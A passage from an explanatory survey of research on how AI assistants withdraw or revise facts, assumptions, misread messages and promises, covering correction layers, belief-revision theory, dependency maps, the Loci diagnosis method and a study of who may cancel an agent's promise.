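The layer accepts a correction if its confidence in the stored claim is below 0.75, or if a document in its collection supports the correction. Otherwise it keeps the claim. If it has no stored claim on that point, it accepts whatever the user says. A revision log records each acceptance and refusal. The layer can admit an error only if the log contains a matching accepted revision, so every admission corresponds to a real change in the store.

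Cochinescu illustrates the rules with an exchange of five turns, which might look like this for the capital of Australia:

1. The user asks for the capital. The model answers Sydney with a confidence of 0.9, so the layer states this plainly and stores it.
2. The user says it is Canberra, but no document supports this. Since 0.9 is above 0.75, the layer keeps Sydney and logs the refusal.
3. The user repeats the correction, and this time a document supports it. The layer stores Canberra with the user as its source and admits the error.
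4. The user asks again. The layer says it believes the capital is Canberra, with mild doubt because the claim came from the user.
5. The user asks about something for which the model has no candidate answer, and the layer declines.

In the second turn, the user was right, but the layer refused the correction. It also didn't tell the user about the refusal, because the prototype logs refusals without expressing disagreement.

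An overconfident model would make such refusals more common. If tuning has made nearly all of its samples agree, neither confidence number will reflect the lost doubt, and only a document could correct a wrong answer. The rule also prevents users from undoing a mistaken correction to a weakly held claim unless they have a supporting document, because the system stores accepted corrections with a fixed confidence of 0.85, which is above the threshold.

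Cochinescu tested the layer on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small chat model, with 60 questions about capitals across 120 scripted conversations. The layer accepted 87.5% of true corrections and 42.0% of false ones. Those rates include 155 corrections on points where the layer had no stored claim, and it accepted all of them. Where it had stored a contrary claim, it accepted 12 of 27 true corrections (44%) and 19 of 131 false ones (15%).

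The layer was therefore better than chance at telling true corrections from false ones, but it rejected more than half of the true ones. Much of its success came from the documents, which covered 34 of the 60 countries and were almost all up to date. With a less complete or older collection, the gap between 44% and 15% would shrink. Cochinescu made this split after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

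Four of the seven checks that Cochinescu had set in advance failed:

- Two concerned calibration, and failed partly because of the scoring. Mildly hedged answers counted as 60% confident but were right 97% of the time, while a version that asserted everything scored almost perfectly because about 90% of its answers were right.
- The store was supposed to reduce self-contradiction by at least 3 percentage points. The model contradicted itself on only 2.9% of repeated questions without a store, so even eliminating the problem fell short.
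- Recording the source was supposed to reduce confident false statements by at least 2 points, but reduced them by 1.2.

The full layer cut confident false statements from 8.7% to 1.8% compared with asserting everything, but it also answered fewer questions (83.3% instead of 92.5%).

When the layer used only token probabilities, its wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance. For example, the model had given one outdated capital an average token probability of 0.94. With agreement between samples, the AUROC was 0.66. But 60 facts are too few to settle whether the choice of confidence measure matters, and both results are compatible with chance when the analysis allows for the same facts appearing in many conversations.

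### Older theories of retraction

Philosophers and computer scientists worked on taking back statements long before chatbots, and three of their ideas recur in these designs.

In dialogue theory, a commitment store is a list of the statements a speaker has publicly taken on. The philosopher Charles Hamblin described them in 1970. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) used commitment stores in 192 political debates involving people and language models. The software follows Henry Prakken's rules, which treat each sentence as one of six moves. Claiming something, or giving a reason with "since", adds statements to the speaker's store. Conceding adds the opponent's claim. Retracting removes a statement, and a speaker who retracts their opening claim loses the debate.

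The rules also restrict replies. If a speaker claims that the state should run hospitals and the opponent asks why, the speaker can give a reason or retract the claim, but can't change the subject. The weak point was that each model judged for itself whether it had conceded or retracted, and Robinson and colleagues warn that some models may be less likely than others to recognise defeat.

The AGM theory of belief revision takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It describes how a consistent set of beliefs *K* should change when a new statement *p* contradicts it. The believer first gives up enough of *K* that it no longer implies "not *p*", and then adds *p*:

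$$K*p=(K\div\neg p)+p$$

Here ÷ stands for removing a belief and + for adding one. The guiding principle is to give up as little as possible. Cochinescu cites the theory as a precursor of the layer but doesn't implement its logic.

Giving up as few beliefs as possible can leave a system with beliefs it no longer has a reason to hold. Suppose an assistant believes that a file is a spreadsheet and concludes from this that duplicate rows are safe to delete. If it then learns that the file isn't a spreadsheet, it has to drop the first belief. The AGM theory permits it to keep the second, because that belief doesn't contradict the new information, even though the only reason for it is gone.

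Truth maintenance, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, handles this case better. A truth maintenance program stores each belief with its justifications. When a premise is withdrawn, the program stops using any belief that relied on it and has no other justification, then does the same for whatever relied on those beliefs. In the example, it would drop the conclusion about duplicates along with the spreadsheet.

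### Tracking what rests on what

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to conversations with language models. One model, the Interpreter, reads each message and labels it with one or more of eight operations, such as observing something, proposing a hypothesis, undermining a claim or revising it. Ordinary software then updates a map of the conversation, which records the claims each claim depends on and whether it is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved.

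Before the system sends a reply, the software can find the record for the reply's claim and trace its links to every record it depends on. If the claim has no record, or if its record or any record it depends on is no longer accepted, the software flags the reply for another attempt, a retraction or human review.

To find the effects of a withdrawn premise β, the software follows the links in the other direction. It starts with the claims that rest directly on β and keeps adding claims that rest on those, until nothing new appears:

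$$X_0=\{\alpha:\beta\in \mathrm{Dep}(\alpha)\},\qquad X_{k+1}=X_k\cup\{\alpha:\mathrm{Dep}(\alpha)\cap X_k\neq\varnothing\}$$

Dep(α) is the set of claims that α rests on. The file-cleaning conversation could have the following map:

| Record | Rests on |
|---|---|
| A. The file is a spreadsheet | nothing |
| B. Duplicate lines are safe to delete | A |
| C. The cleaned file contains every event | B |
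| D. The number of failed logins | C |
| E. Make a backup first | nothing |

If the user withdraws A, the search finds B, then C, then D, and leaves the backup alone. A search that stopped after one step would find only B, and the login count would remain.

He and colleagues prove that the search finds exactly the claims with a recorded path to the withdrawn premise. The proof covers only the dependencies recorded in the map. If the Interpreter never recorded that the login count relied on the cleaned file, the software can't flag the count. The search also flags a claim that rests on two records when only one of them is withdrawn, so an independent second reason needs its own record.

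Two benchmarks tested whether the map helps models answer questions after information has changed. In ReviseQA, the facts of a logic problem change seven times, and the model answers a question about the same conclusion after each change. In the other test, from MemoryAgentBench, the model receives a long stream of facts, more than a third of which are replaced along the way, and has to give current values. Some questions need one fact and others need a chain of them.

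| | ReviseQA: first two changes all correct | All seven correct | Current facts: one fact | Chain of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, full text | 12.7% | 0.8% | 38.3% | 5.5% |
| with retrieval | 35.6% | 14.9% | 46.3% | 4.0% |
| with the map | 54.4% | 20.2% | 97.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o, full text | 47.6% | 16.1% | 40.0% | 6.0% |
| with retrieval | 50.8% | 24.2% | 95.0% | 13.0% |
| with the map | 62.8% | 34.8% | 97.8% | 73.8% |

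On the current-facts test, GPT-4o saw the full text only for the shortest stream. Retrieval searches the text for relevant statements and can return outdated facts alongside current ones. The map supplies only active records, so the model doesn't have to notice that a fact has been replaced. A simpler system that deleted outdated facts might produce much of the gain on single facts, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of deleting them from the benefit of tracking dependencies.

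In these tests, the software received the changes in a structured form. When GPT-4o had to extract them from the raw text, accuracy on ReviseQA changed by at most 2.3 percentage points. But benchmark edits are much more explicit than ordinary conversation. In a scripted conversation among three engineers tracing a fault, Claude Sonnet 4 gave exactly the right set of labels for 63% of turns, even with the current map in its prompt. At the four turns that matter most for withdrawal, where the status of a claim or the engineers' picture of the fault changed, it did so only 30% of the time. Many of the other labels were partly right.

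On long open-ended conversations, the benefit was smaller. For questions whose evidence included a premise that someone later revised, the system scored 0.249 and retrieval scored 0.202. When no premise had been revised, the two scored about the same (0.347 for the system and 0.353 for retrieval).

GPT-4o could also trace dependencies without the map. It was given 64 chains of reasoning, each with a withdrawn step. It identified exactly the right consequences in all 64 when it saw only the chain, and in 61 when the chain was part of a text of about 51,000 tokens. A model that leaves old conclusions in place may therefore be able to find them when asked.

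The map's practical advantage is efficiency. A question about current facts needs a prompt of 97 to 174 tokens, compared with up to 114,500 for the full text, and finding the effects of a withdrawn premise takes less than a microsecond. Most of the computation goes into first reading the conversation. For a stream of about 6,000 tokens, the Interpreter used 96,600 tokens, and the tokens saved by shorter prompts made up for this only after 16 questions.

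### Finding the message that went wrong

In the cases so far, the user has named the mistake. But often a user only says "no, not that one", and the system has to work out which of its earlier interpretations was wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* describes Loci, a method for doing this.

Suppose a user looking for a flight says "not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant wrongly records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. It also correctly records that the flight should be direct and cost under $300. It offers the only flight that fits all three records, and the user rejects it. Loci then works out, for every other flight the user might want, which records would have to be wrong.

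If the software trusts each record 90%, it can multiply by 0.9 for every record that a flight fits and by 0.1 for every record that it conflicts with. With four flights left, the weights might be:

| Remaining flights | Conflicts with | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Two cheap, direct evening flights | "before 6 p.m." | 0.081 |
| One cheap morning flight with a stop | "direct" | 0.081 |
| One expensive, direct evening flight | "before 6 p.m." and "under $300" | 0.009 |

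The weights add up to 0.252. Flights that conflict with "before 6 p.m." account for 0.171 of this, so the chance that this record is wrong is 68%. The figures for "direct" and "under $300" are 32% and 4%. They add up to more than 100% because two records can be wrong at once. In general, if *b*(*x*) is the probability of goal *x* after this weighting, and ℓᵢ(*x*) is 1 when *x* fits record *i* and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

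$$c_i=\sum_x b(x)\,[1-\ell_i(x)]$$

The software then checks the highest-scoring record. If the score is high enough, it removes the record without asking. If the score is moderate, it asks the user to confirm the record, and if the score is low, it keeps everything and carries on.

The researchers tested this in games of Twenty Questions, where Llama 3.1 8B asked the questions, interpreted the replies and made its own mistakes. They counted how many more questions, checks and wrong guesses it needed after its first wrong guess. The average was 41.8 when starting again, 20.2 when checking the most recent records first, and 8.1 with Loci. Starting again took the most steps partly because it also discards correct information, and the model could repeat the same mistake.

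Removing records without asking was sometimes a bad idea. In a version with 200 bird species, always removing the most suspect record took 217 further interactions, while removing it only when confident took 20.5. With hotel and restaurant bookings, always removing it worked best, probably because the assistant could easily ask again for a lost detail.

Llama was also worse than Loci at diagnosing Llama's mistakes. Recovery took longer when Llama ranked the suspect records itself, and Loci reduced the average recovery effort by 41%. The misreading that caused the error may also have distorted Llama's diagnosis, which is a reason to keep the repair outside the model.

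Loci needs a complete list of what the user might want, which is available for flights but not for most memos or scripts. It also assumes that the user's goal stays the same and that the user answers confirmation questions correctly. A user who has changed their mind would look like a user the assistant had misunderstood.

### Who may cancel a promise

Unlike a fact or an assumption, a promise belongs partly to someone else. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), Wei, Shen and colleagues study assistants that serve a whole team in one chat. For example, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and it agrees. Later, someone tells it not to bother. The researchers call Alice the creditor, meaning the person who is owed the promise. Only she, someone she has named, or someone the operator's policy allows can release the assistant from it. Her manager can't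 do so by default, despite outranking her.

An assistant can mistakenly carry out a promise that the creditor has cancelled, or drop one because someone without the authority to cancel it said to. Wei and colleagues measured both mistakes in 1,440 scripted episodes with six models, since an assistant could avoid either one alone by always keeping or always dropping its promises.

Smaller models tended to lose track of cancellations. Qwen3.5-9B booked the room in 69% of cases after the creditor had directly cancelled. It typically replied that it understood and wouldn't book, then booked it anyway a few messages later when the agenda was ready. Qwen3.8-27B, a larger model from the same family, never booked after the creditor's direct cancellation. But without a policy, it dropped the promise in 89% of cases after a colleague directly cancelled, and OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. Some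 models also forgot promises that nobody had cancelled. Qwen3.8-27B forgot 31% of these, which explains part of its 89%.

Almost every model also let a bystander reverse a cancellation. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the models followed the colleague in 67% to 100% of their replies. Only gpt-6.1-sol mostly resisted, following the colleague in 8% of its replies.

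A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel largely fixed the larger models' deference, but didn't stop the smaller ones from acting on cancelled promises. Reminding a model who was owed the promise could make that problem worse. When the software showed Gemma 4 12B a note of the open promise and its creditor after every message, the model carried out 74% of cancelled promises, up from 53%. The note still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. Adding the cancellation to the note lowered the rate to 32%.

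Those notes came from the researchers, who knew the right answers. Wei and colleagues then had five of the models keep their own ledgers, using tools to add a promise and change its status.

| | Carried out cancelled promises: no ledger → ledger | Recorded an invalid cancellation: ledger alone → with policy | Fully correct: policy alone → with ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% → 6% | 67% → 46% | 44% → 48% |
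| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% → 0% | 77% → 1% | 63% → 73% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53% → 4% | 84% → 14% | 59% → 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% → 24% | 85% → 68% | 35% → 40% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% → 0% | 42% → 0% | 49% → 83% |

In four of the five models, the ledger nearly eliminated the tendency to carry out cancelled promises. But without a policy, the models also recorded cancellations from people who had no right to cancel, and then acted on them. The ledger and the policy worked best together, although only gpt-6-luna's improvement over the policy alone was clearly larger than chance would explain. The researchers wrote the original promise and its ledger entry for the models, so the experiment doesn't show whether an assistant would notice every promise it makes.

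### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it withdraws | Who or what can trigger this | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | A reading of the request and the output built on it | The user's clarification | An extra question and a complete rewrite |
| Cochinescu | One stored fact | The user, if confidence is low or a document agrees; a conflicting document | Eight extra samples per new fact; some refused true corrections |
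| He and colleagues | A premise, with a flag on everything that rests on it | A message that the Interpreter reads as a withdrawal | A model call to read each message |
| *Where Did We Go Wrong?* | The interpretation of one or more earlier messages | The user's rejection of a proposal | Confirmation questions; a list of every possible goal |
| Wei and colleagues | A promise | The creditor, a delegate or someone the policy names | Ledger updates and a written policy |

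The designs mostly solve different problems, so a full assistant might need several of them. It could use Loci to find a misread message and a dependency map to find what that message affected. It would also need different rules about who can change each kind of commitment, since Alice can release the assistant from booking her room but can't make Sydney the capital of Australia. None of these studies tests such a combination, and errors could add up if several records rely on the same model's misreading.

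Updating a record also doesn't inform the user. In the file-cleaning example, Lin and colleagues' protocol would produce a better script but wouldn't mention the login count the user had taken from the old one. The dependency map could flag that count if the Interpreter had recorded its source, but the assistant would still have to tell the user.
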